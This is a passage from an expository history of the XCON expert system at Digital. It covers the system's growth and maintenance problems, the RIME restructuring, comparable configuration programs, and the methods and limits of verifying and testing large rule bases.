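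The two accounts are compatible, since a person can learn to correct individual rules well before being ready to take responsibility for the whole program. Neither author tested how well the new maintainers could predict the effect of a change. There is also no comparison with ordinary software, which can take newcomers months to learn too. McDermott had some grounds for thinking ordinary methods would have done worse. Digital had failed several times to automate configuration with conventional programs, while XCON was ready for regular use after less than one person-year.

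At the end of his 1981 article, McDermott worried that many of XCON's supporters did not realize that it "will always make mistakes". He suspected that they expected it to be free of bugs once it was finished, like a program, whereas he thought of it as an expert, and "when experts are finished, on the other hand, they're dead." This contrast overstates the reliability of conventional programs, since large ones seldom lose all their bugs either. But there were particular reasons to expect XCON to keep making mistakes. Digital kept introducing components, which required new descriptions and sometimes new rules. Its experts also could not list the exceptions in advance, so a missing rule would often go unnoticed until XCON produced a wrong configuration for a real customer.

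## What happened as XCON grew to thousands of rules?

XCON had about 1,000 rules when Digital's engineers took over its maintenance from Carnegie Mellon. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that by 1987 it had 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. Judith Bachant knew the program well, having written an article with McDermott in 1984 about their "four years in the trenches" with it. Summaries of XCON's history often give its final size as 2,500 rules. Polit also gives that number, but in an edited version of a 1983 talk, before the program had finished growing.

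### From 1,000 rules to 6,200

The rule base grew along with the range of machines XCON had to configure. In early 1980 XCON handled one computer, with about 420 components. When Polit gave his talk, it handled every VAX-11 system that Digital made in the United States and some orders for other machines. Neumann (1988), in *Configuration Expert Systems*, a study of four such programs, puts the number of parts at about 20,000. If the two counts are comparable, the number of parts had grown nearly fiftyfold since 1980, and the number of rules about eightfold. Most new parts probably needed an entry in the database but no rule of their own.

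Between Polit's talk and 1987, XCON gained about 3,700 rules, or more than 900 a year. By comparison, Michie's system had grown by about two rules a week. Changing existing rules was a bigger job than adding new ones, since half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed each year. That is 3,100 rules a year, or about 12 every working day.

The figure could cover anything from a corrected number to a complete rewrite, so the size of a typical change is unclear. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, a 1993 paper by Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues about a configuration program at AT&T, gives a slightly different version. It cites a Digital estimate that 40 to 50 percent of XCON's "product knowledge" changed each year, which need not mean the same share of its rules. Even at 40 percent, an engineer's knowledge of XCON would have gone out of date quickly.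 If half the rules, chosen at random, had changed each year, only a quarter would have been untouched after two years. In practice, some rules probably changed several times while others stayed the same.

XCON also acquired companion programs. XSEL helped sales representatives put together an order that suited the customer, then passed it to XCON. XSITE helped prepare the customer's site. When Carnegie Mellon delivered XSEL, XCON's maintainers had no time to maintain a second system, so Digital had to train other people. By the end of the decade, Digital had what *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (1989) called "a core of configuration systems".

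### Orders, accuracy and savings

By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95 to 98 percent, according to *Configuration with R1/XCon*, a set of teaching notes from Middlesex University. That averages roughly 1,000 orders a month since the program went into regular use, so about 20 to 50 configurations a month would have been wrong. In 1980, Digital's plants reported problems with about 40 percent of orders, a far higher rate, although many of those problems did not come from XCON's rules. The notes do not define accuracy, so the two figures may not measure the same thing.

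The Middlesex notes estimate XCON's savings at $25 million a year. A text from the University of Auckland reports Digital's claim that XCON saved it around $40 million a year in the cost of errors, and adds that the system itself cost many millions. Both accounts are second-hand. A net figure would have to subtract maintenance, which Polit thought was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

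Digital's own people said XCON worked well. Polit called the program of 1983 "far superior" to the one that Carnegie Mellon had delivered. Soloway and colleagues describe its performance in 1987 as satisfactory, and Bachant (1988), in *RIME*, writes that it was in extensive daily use and performed well. But Soloway and colleagues also report that XCON was becoming harder and harder to change. Digital was already writing a successor in a new rule-based language called RIME. The title of van de Brug, Bachant and McDermott's 1986 article, *The Taming of R1*, suggests that the people working on XCON had been trying to bring it under control for some time.

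### Why each change became harder

In 1979 McDermott could usually find a faulty rule at once and fix it by adding a more specific copy. Eight years later, XCON's developers had trouble getting the rules to apply in the right order. Neumann reports two of the reasons they gave, which came from an analysis of the program's code. One was that developers had used all kinds of tricks over the years to force rules into a particular order, so the code had no consistent style. The other was that some rules served more than one situation, so anyone who wanted to change one could not be sure what it had originally been for.

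Neumann's own explanation is that XCON's rules mixed two kinds of knowledge. One kind concerns which configurations are valid, for example which parts are compatible. The other concerns the order in which to make decisions. He illustrates the mixture with a rule called ASSIGN-POWER-SUPPLY-1, which belongs to the same context as Supply-2 and Supply-7. It can be called Supply-1 for short:

- Supply-1: If the current context is assigning a power supply, a module of any type is in a cabinet at a known position, the cabinet has space for a power supply, no power supply is available, and XCON knows which voltage and frequency the components use, then choose a supply that matches and include it in the order.

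This rule is based on the fact that a module needs a power supply of the right voltage and frequency. The rule does not state this fact, so a reader has to infer it from what XCON does in one particular situation.

The conditions also have different purposes. The context condition only controls when the rule can apply. The voltage and frequency condition makes sure that XCON has the information it needs to choose a part. The condition that no power supply is available prevents XCON from adding a part that the customer has already ordered, and it leaves the next step to other rules when there is a supply to install. Once Supply-1 has added a supply, Supply-2 can put it in the cabinet, although neither rule refers to the other.

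Suppose Digital introduced a module that could share its neighbor's power supply. An engineer might add a condition to Supply-1 so that XCON would not order a supply for the new module. But Supply-2 would still match whenever a spare supply was available, and would install it. To make the change properly, the engineer would need to know that both rules depend on the unstated assumption that each module has its own supply.

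Neumann reprints 200 cycles of an early XCON trace, in which XCON fills two cabinets. XCON enters the context for assigning a power supply six times, so a change to one of that context's rules could affect the run in six places. The order of the smaller subtasks also varies. In the first cabinet, XCON adds unibus adaptors before massbus adaptors, which connect disk and tape drives. In the second, it adds the massbus adaptors first. An engineer could therefore predict that XCON would fill one cabinet after another, but not the order of the steps within each.

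Neumann calls XCON's control of its task "remarkable" because the program hardly ever had to undo a decision, but he criticizes its language, OPS5. The language gave developers no direct way to specify the order of steps, so they had to produce it through the conditions of individual rules and the engine's conflict resolution. He thinks this might not matter much in a small system but becomes significant in one as large as XCON.

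He was not a neutral observer, since he was helping to develop PLAKON, a configuration tool that relied much less on rules. However, his diagnosis fits the developers' complaints. A programmer who has just written a trick to make one rule wait for another can understand it easily enough. Someone who finds it years later among thousands of rules has a much harder time, because they have to work out whether a condition describes the hardware or only delays the rule.

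### How RIME organized the rules

RIME kept the rules but gave developers explicit ways to group them, order them and limit what each one does. Neumann describes three.

Developers group rules with a common purpose into a *problem space*, which corresponds to a subtask such as assigning a power supply. XCON's contexts had already divided the task this way, but a context was only a label that each rule had to test for.

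Developers can also give a problem space a *method*, a standard sequence of steps for solving problems of that kind. RIME then supplies rules that keep the steps in order. Many of XCON's subtasks suit a method with four steps, which Neumann presents in a highly simplified form:

1. Propose: suggest operators, or possible actions, for the current goal.
2. Eliminate: judge which of them are appropriate and discard the rest.
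3. Apply: carry out what remains.
4. Evaluate: review the goal, then either repeat the steps or leave the problem space.

Finally, RIME has *rule templates*, which define the permitted kinds of rule. Developers must fit each new rule into one of these templates, which prevents the mixture of styles that had made XCON's code hard to read.

As an example, the table shows how the power supply rules might look under this method. It is a sketch, not Digital's code, and covers Supply-1, Supply-2, Supply-7 and the rule that adds a missing regulator to the order.

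| Step | Rules in the problem space for assigning a power supply |
|---|---|
| Propose | For a module without a power supply, suggest four operators: order a supply, order a regulator, install a supply alone, install a supply with a regulator. |
| Eliminate | Discard "order a supply" if a suitable one is available. If none is available, discard the other three. |
| | Discard "install a supply alone" if the module is a unibus adaptor. If it is any other module, discard both operators that involve a regulator. |
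| | Discard "order a regulator" if one is available. If none is available, discard "install a supply with a regulator". |
| Apply | Carry out the remaining operator. |
| Evaluate | If the module now has its power supply, leave the problem space. Otherwise, start again. |

Suppose XCON has just placed a unibus adaptor, and a power supply is available but no regulator. In the first round, the elimination rules discard every operator except "order a regulator". XCON adds the regulator to the order, finds that the adaptor still has no power supply, and starts a second round. This time only "install a supply with a regulator" remains. XCON installs both parts and leaves the problem space.

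The old rules produce the same result, but only because the special-case strategy gives Supply-7 priority over Supply-2. In the sketch, the exception is an explicit reason to discard an operator, so a maintainer can find it without knowing how the engine resolves conflicts.

The new arrangement also makes a missing rule easier to notice. Without Supply-7, the old XCON keeps running and leaves out the regulator. If somebody deletes the sketch's proposal to install both parts, XCON orders the regulator but then has no operator for the adaptor, so it gets stuck at a known step in a named problem space, with its goal unfinished.

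This clarity requires at least seven statements in place of four rules, and a developer has to decide whether each new piece of knowledge is a reason to propose something or to reject it. The experts tended to say "do this, unless that," which suggests that they could often make the distinction. But an elimination rule that nobody had thought of would be missing in any language.

RIME's structure also applies mainly within a subtask. A longer cable could still lead a rule in another context to add a repeater. Dividing the rules into problem spaces would not remove this connection, because it comes from the hardware, but the division would at least show which subtask each rule belongs to.

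Bachant was also interested in a *knowledge-acquisition tool*, a program that would help people add configuration knowledge without programming the rules by hand. Such a tool needs a precise description of the task, and she wrote that Digital's understanding of XCON's task "appears incomplete" for this purpose, even though the program did the task well every day. The rules contained enough knowledge to configure computers, but Digital could not get a general account of how configuration works just by reading them. She presents RIME as a methodology that lays some of the groundwork for such a tool and helps knowledge engineers in the meantime.

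### Did RIME make XCON easier to change?

Soloway and colleagues assessed RIME while Digital was still writing the new version of XCON, so they were evaluating its potential to make maintenance easier. Digital took the maintenance problem seriously enough to rewrite a program that had thousands of rules and performed satisfactorily, but that decision is not evidence that the new version solved the problem.

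A convincing test would assign the same changes to two comparable groups of engineers, one working on the old version and the other on RIME. It would record how long each change took and how many other configurations it broke. Even then, a rewritten program has an advantage unrelated to the language, because people who rewrite a program after years of experience with it are likely to tidy it up, as McDermott's group did in 1980.

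Outside accounts from the following years are of limited help, but Wright and colleagues wrote in 1993 that Digital had to develop special techniques to make maintenance easier and more cost-effective, citing Bachant's work. They single out its division of the rules into modules, which let each maintainer specialize in part of the product range. Digital did this partly because its product knowledge had become too complex for one person to maintain. Specialization lets an engineer know a few hundred of the thousands of rules well, but it leaves fewer people able to see how a change in one module will affect another.

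### Other remedies

XCON became a standard example for people who wanted to improve on rules. In *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991) thought a major difficulty with large rule bases was that nobody had clearly specified what each rule was for. In their system, CLASP, a rule's action is always to perform a named operation, and separate pieces of code, called *methods*, specify how to carry it out in different situations.

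For example, one rule performs the operation "display status" when the driver of a car opens the door. One method for this operation warns the driver if a tire is low, and another warns if the brake fluid is low. A reader can see the rule's purpose from the operation's name without reading the methods. A developer can add a warning without editing the rule.

Each operation also has its own stated procedure for choosing among methods that match. The car's status display uses two filters. One discards any method that has a more specific alternative, and the other selects all that remain, so the driver gets every relevant warning. In XCON, by contrast, one conflict resolution strategy applied to the whole rule base.

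CLASP automatically determines which method is more specific. For the same operation, one method is more specific than another if the second is applicable whenever the first is. CLASP tests this using definitions of the terms in the methods. For example, if all children of a "successful father" are college graduates by definition, CLASP can infer that a condition about a successful father and his daughter is a special case of a condition about a person and a child who is a college graduate. Applied to XCON, the same idea would let a system establish before any run that a situation with a unibus adaptor is a special case of a situation with a module of any type. The system could then show an engineer that Supply-7 takes precedence over Supply-2.

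Yen and colleagues claim that this makes rules more predictable, but they support the claim with a simple example, not a large system in use. CLASP's behavior also still depends partly on the order in which people define methods. By default, if several methods remain after the other filters, CLASP picks the most recently defined one, so an engineer who reads the methods without knowing that order could still be surprised.

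GTE, a telephone company, faced similar problems with COMPASS, a large expert system that helped maintain an electronic telephone exchange. Prerau, Gunderson and colleagues used a development tool that combined several styles of programming. They report in *Maintainability techniques in developing large expert systems* (1990) that they developed and successfully applied techniques to make the system easier to maintain. Their approach was to plan for maintainability while building a system, whereas Digital adopted RIME after XCON had been in use for years.

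AT&T moved further away from XCON's design with PROSE, its program for configuring telephone switching and transmission equipment. Wright and colleagues put the product knowledge in a separate module that describes which configurations are valid. For example, one product has a shelf whose seven slots hold two types of circuit pack, signal packs and monitoring packs. The module limits the number of signal packs to seven minus the number of monitoring packs. If an engineer asks for two monitoring packs and six signal packs, PROSE detects a contradiction, because only five slots are left for signal packs.

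This statement is a fact about the shelf, and it remains true regardless of the order in which PROSE makes its decisions. PROSE can also use the same knowledge base both to generate a configuration from a few requirements and to check one that a customer has drawn up by hand. Supply-1 is much less flexible because it prescribes what to do at one point in building a configuration.

PROSE's language also detects some inconsistencies when developers compile the knowledge base, and others during testing. Wright and colleagues compare this to a compiler rejecting a number where a program needs text. They found that product experts could understand the descriptions with a little help, so a developer and an expert could go through them together and clear up misunderstandings. Digital's experts could not check XCON's rules this way in 1980.

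AT&T's task was smaller, however. Wright and colleagues estimate that their first product had perhaps 100,000 or more possible configurations, and it consisted of at most nine equipment frames. XCON's early database alone allowed about 10⁷² combinations of components, although most would not have worked. XCON also had to determine where every part went and how to connect it. PROSE's success shows that AT&T could keep product facts separate from the order of decisions for its own equipment, but it is weaker evidence that Digital could have done the same for all of XCON. PROSE also had some rules, which added descriptions to an object once the program had classified it.

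Siemens had already built a large configuration program in which rules played only a minor part. Neumann describes this 1985 program, SICONFEX, which configured the operating system of Siemens's process control computers. It combined rules with object hierarchies, ordinary functions and other techniques, and was about as large as a rule-based system with several thousand rules. Its developers found that organizing the knowledge took more effort than the popular literature on expert systems had led them to expect. They still had to gather knowledge from human experts, who supplied about 200 rules for the main part of the task, and had to add many more guidelines themselves.

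### How much of the trouble came from the rules?

Any program that configured Digital's computers would have needed frequent changes, because the computers kept changing. AT&T faced the same pressure without XCON's style of rules. Wright and colleagues report that some AT&T products changed almost as fast as Digital's, but that their main problem was having no control over when the changes came. A configuration program that cannot handle a new product on the day it goes on sale is of little use for ordering it. Developers working to such deadlines have a strong incentive to use any trick that makes the program work and to put off tidying it.

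Soloway and colleagues found XCON increasingly difficult to change. The developers attributed this to earlier changes, which had left behind inconsistent tricks and rules whose purposes nobody could be sure of. The changing product line explains why XCON needed so many changes, but it does not fully explain why they became harder to make. They need not have become harder if each change had left the rule base as clear as before.

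Size made this worse, since an engineer has to search more rules for possible side effects. But size alone is a poor measure of how hard a system is to maintain. Six thousand rules written in a uniform style, each with a recorded purpose, might be easier to maintain than two thousand with no consistent style or recorded purposes.

Staffing may also have contributed. McDermott had written or supervised most of the original rules, and he could remember why a condition was there. After 1981 that knowledge had to pass from person to person. Polit reports that trained AI staff were scarce, that groups within Digital competed for them, and that some people who had worked on XCON formed a new group to build other systems. Such turnover would make unexplained tricks a bigger problem, because the people who wrote them would no longer be around to explain them. How many people left XCON, and what knowledge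 they took with them, is harder to establish than the size of the rule base.

Programmers of large conventional systems also take shortcuts under pressure, leave their reasons unrecorded and move to other jobs. Unlike them, XCON's developers had to express the order of steps indirectly, through conditions and the engine's preferences, so their shortcuts were mixed in with facts about computers. A fair estimate of how much this added to the problems would require a conventional program of similar size, for a product line that changed as quickly, but Digital's attempts to write one had failed. There were also few other rule-based systems to compare XCON with. In the same year that Soloway and colleagues published their assessment, *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) described its system as one of very few that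 had ever entered regular operation.

### Could anyone predict what XCON would do?

Soloway and colleagues wrote that XCON performed satisfactorily and was increasingly difficult to change. In Neumann's account, the developers had trouble ensuring the order of the rules and identifying the original purpose of some of them. These statements from people who worked on XCON are more limited than the claim that by the late 1980s no engineer could predict its behavior.

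Later descriptions by outsiders are more dramatic. Yen and colleagues call the maintenance of XCON a "nightmare", although they too acknowledge that its performance was satisfactory. Digital rewrote XCON to make it easier to change, while the old version kept configuring orders. The Middlesex notes state that expensive rewriting was needed "to restore the operation of the system", which suggests that XCON had stopped working, but Bachant's description of a program in extensive daily use contradicts this.

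The strong claim is also too broad, because an engineer might want to predict several different things about XCON. The easiest is whether it will produce an acceptable configuration for an ordinary order. If its accuracy was 95 to 98 percent, someone who had never read a rule could have answered yes every time and been right at least 95 percent of the time. An experienced configurer could presumably have predicted much of the layout too, since XCON was supposed to follow the same technical constraints as a person.

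Engineers would have found it much harder to predict which 2 to 5 percent of orders XCON would get wrong. They would have had to notice that a rule was missing or that two rules would combine badly, and they would probably have already corrected any fault they noticed. The remaining errors were therefore mostly ones nobody had foreseen.

Predicting the effect of a change lies somewhere between these. Digital's engineers changed thousands of rules a year, and the program still performed satisfactorily. They could hardly have managed this if they had no idea what their changes would do. But they may have relied on running XCON on sample orders and correcting whatever went wrong, as McDermott had done in 1979, which requires much less foresight. Satisfactory performance is therefore evidence that Digital could control XCON, but it doesn't show that the engineers could predict what a change would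 do.

The exact sequence in which rules applied was the least predictable part of XCON's behavior. McDermott had considered it more or less impossible to work out every sequence when XCON had 772 rules, and a rule base eight times as large would not have made it easier. For most customer orders this did not matter, because different sequences could lead to the same configuration. It did matter when a developer needed one rule to apply before another, and XCON's developers reported difficulty with this.

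## How far can a large rule base be tested or verified?

Developers can look for errors in a rule base in two ways before its users find them. *Verification* checks the rules for internal faults, such as contradictions and gaps. *Validation* checks whether the system's answers are good enough for its task, usually by running it on sample cases and having experts judge the results. Preece's *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering* repeats the software engineer Barry Boehm's slogan that verification is "building the system right" and validation is "building the right system".

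A rule base can pass a check for contradictions and fail a test on sample cases, or the reverse. Its rules may be consistent but still recommend the wrong drug, or it may get every sample case right but contain a contradiction that none of those cases triggered.

XCON's test on 50 orders was validation, and TEIRESIAS started from a case that MYCIN had got wrong, so both needed a program that already worked. The builders of ONCOCIN, the Stanford chemotherapy program, wanted to catch mistakes while they were still writing the rules. They wrote a checking program that Preece and Shinghal's *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification* describes as the first known to detect such faults in a rule base.

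### Five kinds of fault

The table gives a two-rule example of each standard fault, using the program that advises on a car that will not start.

| Fault | Two rules | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | If the headlights are dim and the horn is faint, the battery is weak. If the horn is faint and the headlights are dim, the battery is weak. | The rules differ only in the order of their conditions. |
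| Conflict | If the headlights are dim, the battery is weak. If the headlights are dim, the battery is sound. | The same fact leads to incompatible conclusions. |
| Subsumption | If the headlights are dim, the battery is weak. If the headlights are dim and the horn is faint, the battery is weak. | Whenever the longer rule succeeds, the shorter one does too. |
| Circularity | If the battery is weak, the alternator is faulty. If the alternator is faulty, the battery is weak. | Each conclusion depends on the other. |
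| Missing rule | If the battery is weak, advise charging it. If the battery is dead, advise replacing it. | Neither rule covers a sound battery. |

The harm these patterns do depends on the inference engine. If the engine stops at the first rule that succeeds, a duplicate is harmless until somebody edits one copy and not the other. In MYCIN a duplicate would count the same evidence twice, so two copies of a rule with a certainty factor of 0.5 would together contribute 0.75. Subsumption can be deliberate, because an expert may want the more specific rule to add a little weight. Loops can be deliberate too. Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, note that many engines check for loops, and that a loop is usable if the user can supply one of the facts in it. They therefore call all these patterns *anomalies*, or symptoms of probable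 errors.

ONCOCIN's builders thought that only a conflict between rules was certain to be an error, but whether two rules conflict depends on the inference engine. A checker that ignored XCON's special-case strategy would report a conflict between Supply-2 and Supply-7, and would do the same for many other intended exceptions.

### ONCOCIN's rule checker

Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, describe how the checker worked. ONCOCIN's rules were easier to check than MYCIN's because they had no certainty factors. Each rule set the value of one item, such as a dose, and stated the context in which it applied, such as a particular drug in a particular combination of drugs. The checker could therefore divide the rule base into small groups, each containing the rules that set the same item in the same context. For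 each group, it did the following:

1. List every item that the rules' conditions mention.
2. Make a table with a row for each possible combination of those items' values.
3. Enter the rules that would succeed in each row, with their conclusions.
4. Report rows where rules duplicate or contradict each other, and rows with no rule at all.

The published example concerns the dose of Cytoxan in a drug combination called CVP. Seven rules set this dose. Their conditions mention three items with two possible values each, so a table of all the combinations has eight rows.

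| Do blood counts call for a lower dose? | First cycle of chemotherapy? | First cycle after significant radiation? | Rules that can succeed | Checker's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | 80, 76 (default) | |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 667, 67 | Redundancy |
| No | Yes | No | 76 (default) | |
| Yes | Yes | No | None | Missing rule |
| No | No | Yes | 82, 76 (default) | |
| Yes | No | Yes | 600, 69 | Conflict |
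| No | No | No | 76 (default) | |
| Yes | No | No | None | Missing rule |

Rules 80 and 76 give different doses, but Rule 76 is a default that the engine tries only after the ordinary rules have failed. The checker took this into account and reported no conflict. Rules 600 and 69 are both ordinary rules that start from 250 milligrams per square meter or the previous dose, whichever is lower, but only Rule 69 then reduces the dose because of the patient's blood counts. ONCOCIN stopped at the first rule that succeeded, so the dose would have depended on which rule it tried first.

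For each missing rule, the checker could print the conditions in English and leave the dose blank for the expert to fill in. It found rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked, as well as conflicts and duplicates, most of which arose because a rule had the wrong context. It once proposed a rule for a meaningless combination of values, and while discussing it the group realized that several yes-or-no items would make more sense as different values of a single item. Both specialists and knowledge engineers found the tables much easier to interpret than a list of rules. Suwa and colleagues do not report how many errors the checker caught or missed.

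The checker assumed that every combination of values needs a rule, which produces false alarms when a combination doesn't occur. A later version of the article, *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, gives the example that no infants are alcoholics. In MYCIN, the order of Rule 535's conditions had already accounted for much the same fact. A checker has to get such facts from an expert.

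The tables also grow quickly. If *p* items can each take *m* values, the table has *m*<sup>*p*</sup> rows. Three yes-or-no items need 8 rows, 10 need 1,024, and 30 need more than a billion. The method was practical for ONCOCIN because contexts kept the groups small. Preece and colleagues had two rule bases of their own, with about 150 and 500 rules, in which over 90 percent of the rules set the same item, so dividing the rules by what they conclude would hardly have helped.

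### Faults that span several rules

ONCOCIN's checker compared rules only within a group, so it could not find a fault that arose from a chain of rules. CHECK, a program for Lockheed's expert system shell, could find some of these faults. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* (Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues, 1987) lists the faults it looked for, which included circular chains, conditions that nothing could satisfy, and conclusions that nothing used. CHECK also drew a chart of which rules depended on which.

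CHECK compared every pair of rules in three ways: conditions with conditions, conclusions with conclusions, and one rule's conclusion with the other's conditions. It used the last comparison to find possible links between rules, then searched those links for loops. A computer could do this even for XCON's 19 million pairs of rules.

Pairwise comparison still misses some contradictions. Take three rules:

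- If the headlights are dim, the battery is weak.
- If the battery is weak, advise charging it.
- If the headlights are dim, advise against charging the battery.

The two pieces of advice conflict, but CHECK would not report them because the rules that give them have different conditions. KB-Reducer, a program from AT&T Bell Laboratories, would report them. It works out which combinations of original inputs lead to each conclusion, starting with rules that use only inputs, then moving to rules that depend on other rules. Here, it would find that dim headlights lead to both conflicting pieces of advice.

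*Knowledge-Base Reduction*, by Ginsberg, describes a method that in principle finds every contradiction and redundancy in a rule base made of simple true-or-false statements. Any method with that guarantee can take an impossibly long time in the worst case, but Ginsberg found this one feasible for fairly complex real systems. It is much more practical today because programs called satisfiability solvers can often handle problems with millions of conditions.

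KB-Reducer's results are fully meaningful only if the engine applies every rule whose conditions hold and never withdraws a conclusion. XCON met neither requirement, because its engine chose one matching rule at a time and its rules constantly changed facts. A full list of the conclusions its rules could support would have included many that XCON never reached.

### How many faults do the tools find?

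Preece and Shinghal ran a checker called COVER on five systems that their developers had already tested and delivered, and it found real errors. One was in a NASA program that diagnosed faults in an astronaut's maneuvering unit. A rule required one control to be off and the gyro to be on, which could not both be true, so the rule could never apply. The rule should have required the control to be on.

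A subtler error came from DISPLAN, a program that planned care for patients in Britain. If a patient was homeless, one rule recorded "no" for going home, and another marked every category of home assessment as irrelevant. Both rules were reasonable, but "going home" was a category of home assessment, so the program could give it two incompatible values.

Other reports were false alarms. In a Bell Canada program that diagnosed equipment faults, COVER proposed a rule for the case where a fuse had not blown but the user had replaced it. The program asked about a replacement only if the fuse had blown, so it needed no such rule.

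The size of a rule base was a poor guide to its number of anomalies. Preece's *Building the Right System Right* reports 66 anomalies, 40 of them conflicts, among DISPLAN's 405 rules or similar components, but only 17 among the Bell Canada program's 1,060. Preece and Shinghal suggest that DISPLAN had more because its rules relied heavily on variables, as in the rule about "every category", and variables give an author more chances to overlook a case. The simplest checks took seconds on all five systems. Tracing every chain took hours on the Bell Canada program but minutes or less on the others, whose chains were short.

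Researchers have planted faults in rule bases to estimate what proportion of them a method catches. Kirani, Zualkernan and Tsai at the University of Minnesota did this with a 41-rule program about chip manufacturing. They compared a simple checker with two kinds of testing. One chose cases according to what the program was supposed to do, and the other chose cases that would exercise its different parts.

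| Stage at which the fault entered | Checker | Cases chosen by task | Cases chosen to exercise the parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 38% | 75% | 54% |
| Design | 27% | 92% | 68% |
| Implementation | 19% | 62% | 74% |

The checker did badly, but it could compare only pairs of rules, and the program was small enough to test exhaustively, unlike larger systems.

In a controlled experiment on two nuclear power systems, groups with a checking tool found almost twice as many planted faults as groups who only read the rules, in 18 percent less time and with half as many false alarms. Groups using one tool, an improved version of COVER, found 59 percent of the faults. At the University of Savoie, researchers planted faults in three copies of a 207-rule aerospace program and applied two checkers and a program that generated test cases. Together the three tools found at least 61 percent of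 the faults in each copy. Fewer than 29 percent of the detected faults were found by more than one tool, which is a good reason to use several.

These studies date from the 1990s and cover only a few systems. The percentages also depend on which faults the researchers chose to plant, and real errors may be harder to find. Preece calls collective knowledge about these methods "very limited", although he thinks knowledge about testing ordinary software was not much better. He cites a survey in which developers of business expert systems said their most common method was having people read the rules, which he considers arguably the least reliable method.

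### Rules that are consistent but wrong

ONCOCIN's Rule 80 gives a dose of 250 milligrams per square meter. If somebody had typed 2,500, the checker's table would still have had one ordinary rule in that row, and the report would have been the same. Verification can compare a rule only with other rules or with separately stated facts about the field, so it can't detect this mistake unless the rule base contains another statement about how large a dose can be.

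A rule can also become wrong without anyone editing it. *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems* (Bench-Capon and Coenen, 1992) gives an example from British pension law. One section of an act entitled people to a certain pension if they had been over pensionable age on July 5, 1948. Another section set that age at 65 for men and 60 for women. An expert might combine the two into a convenient rule that the pension goes to men born before July 5, 1883, and women born before July 5, 1888. If Parliament then changed the pensionable age, the rule might be out of date, but a maintainer could not find it by searching for 65 or 60, and it would still be consistent with the rest of the rule base.

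Bench-Capon and Coenen, at the University of Liverpool, proposed keeping the two sections as separate rules, each linked to its source. Their test case was a system for handling British Coal employees' injury claims. Court decisions, new regulations, company policy and other developments could bring as many as 100 relevant changes a year. *Two Aspects of the Validation and Verification of Knowledge-Based Systems*, by Bench-Capon, Coenen and colleagues, describes a "provenance" tool that follows the links from a faulty rule back to its source text, and a "jeopardy" tool that follows them from a changed text to every rule that might need revision. A person still has to judge whether each rule is a fair reading of the law, but can compare it with the relevant passage.

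Checking rules individually requires each rule to mean the same thing wherever it appears. Bench-Capon and Coenen objected to conflict resolution because it makes it impossible to judge whether a rule is correct out of context. For example, XCON's Supply-2 rule looks wrong for unibus adaptors when read alone. Bench-Capon and Coenen believed that doubts about maintenance were the greatest barrier to using such systems in practice, and cited XCON's "ever growing team" of maintainers as a warning.

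### Finding the rules that a change might affect

The maintainers of a rule base for the Hubble Space Telescope faced a similar difficulty. Its original designer had handed it over to someone with little experience of the project. The rules were written in OPS5, the language of XCON, and kept in separate files for separate goals. This organization made it easy to find examples to copy when adding a rule, but Lindenmayer and colleagues called working out what else the new rule might affect a "formidable problem".

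Other developers had suggested using a program to cluster rules that shared many facts, with some kinds of sharing weighted more heavily than others. Lindenmayer and colleagues thought the weights were rather arbitrary. Subtle interactions could also remain within and between groups, and the method might produce many groups.

They preferred to map the connections directly. In their network, an arrow runs from one rule to another if the first rule's action could create a fact that matches one of the second rule's conditions. A rule base with *n* rules can have at most *n*² arrows, counting arrows from a rule to itself. The number of arrows divided by *n*² measures how tightly the rules are coupled. A rule base with 100 rules and 500 arrows would score 0.05. If the score is 1, any rule could interfere with any other.

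When an engineer adds a rule that removes a certain kind of fact, the network shows which rules create such facts, and arrows from those rules lead to all the others that use them. The new rule might directly disturb any of the rules that use these facts. The same method would have revealed XCON's connection between a longer cable and the need for a repeater, although the two rules belong to different contexts. But McDermott had found that the facts one XCON rule adds partly match the conditions of many others, so an engineer might have had a long list to check. The network shows only what could be affected, given some set of facts. In 1987 Lindenmayer and colleagues had not yet built the tool, so they could not report how long such lists were in practice.

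### How much can test cases establish?

A program with 30 yes-or-no inputs has 2<sup>30</sup>, or 1,073,741,824, possible cases. A computer that ran a million cases a second would finish in about 18 minutes, but somebody would have to decide whether each answer was right. Digital's experts spent about an hour on each of XCON's later test orders. At that rate, checking all the answers would take one person more than 120,000 years, working without a break.

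If the engine gives priority to the newest facts, the order in which they arrive multiplies the number of cases. If 10 of the 30 inputs could arrive in any order, there would be 3,628,800 possible orders and nearly 4 quadrillion cases.

Structure can greatly reduce the number of test cases. If the 30 inputs fall into three groups of 10 that never affect one another, testers need only 3 × 1,024, or 3,072, cases. This is why contexts helped ONCOCIN's checker so much. But the testers have to know that the groups are independent, which is hard to establish in a program like XCON.

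Most developers therefore test a sample. Suwa and colleagues warn that even hundreds of test runs can rarely guarantee that a rule base is free of errors, but a clean sample does support a weaker claim. Suppose a program gives the wrong answer on a proportion *p* of cases. The probability that it gets *n* randomly chosen cases right is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the error rates that a clean sample makes implausible, set this probability to 5 percent and solve for *p*:

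*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

If a program passes all 50 test cases, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that its true error rate is below about 5.8 percent. A program with an error rate at or above that level would have at most a 5 percent chance of passing every case. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a quick estimate of this limit, which here is 6 percent.

A program that gets 2 percent of cases wrong still has a 36 percent chance of passing 50 in a row. At XCON's later volume of roughly 1,000 orders a month, an error rate at the upper bound of 5.8 percent would mean 58 wrong configurations each month. To lower that bound to 1 percent, testers need 299 cases with no errors, and to lower it to 0.1 percent, 2,995.

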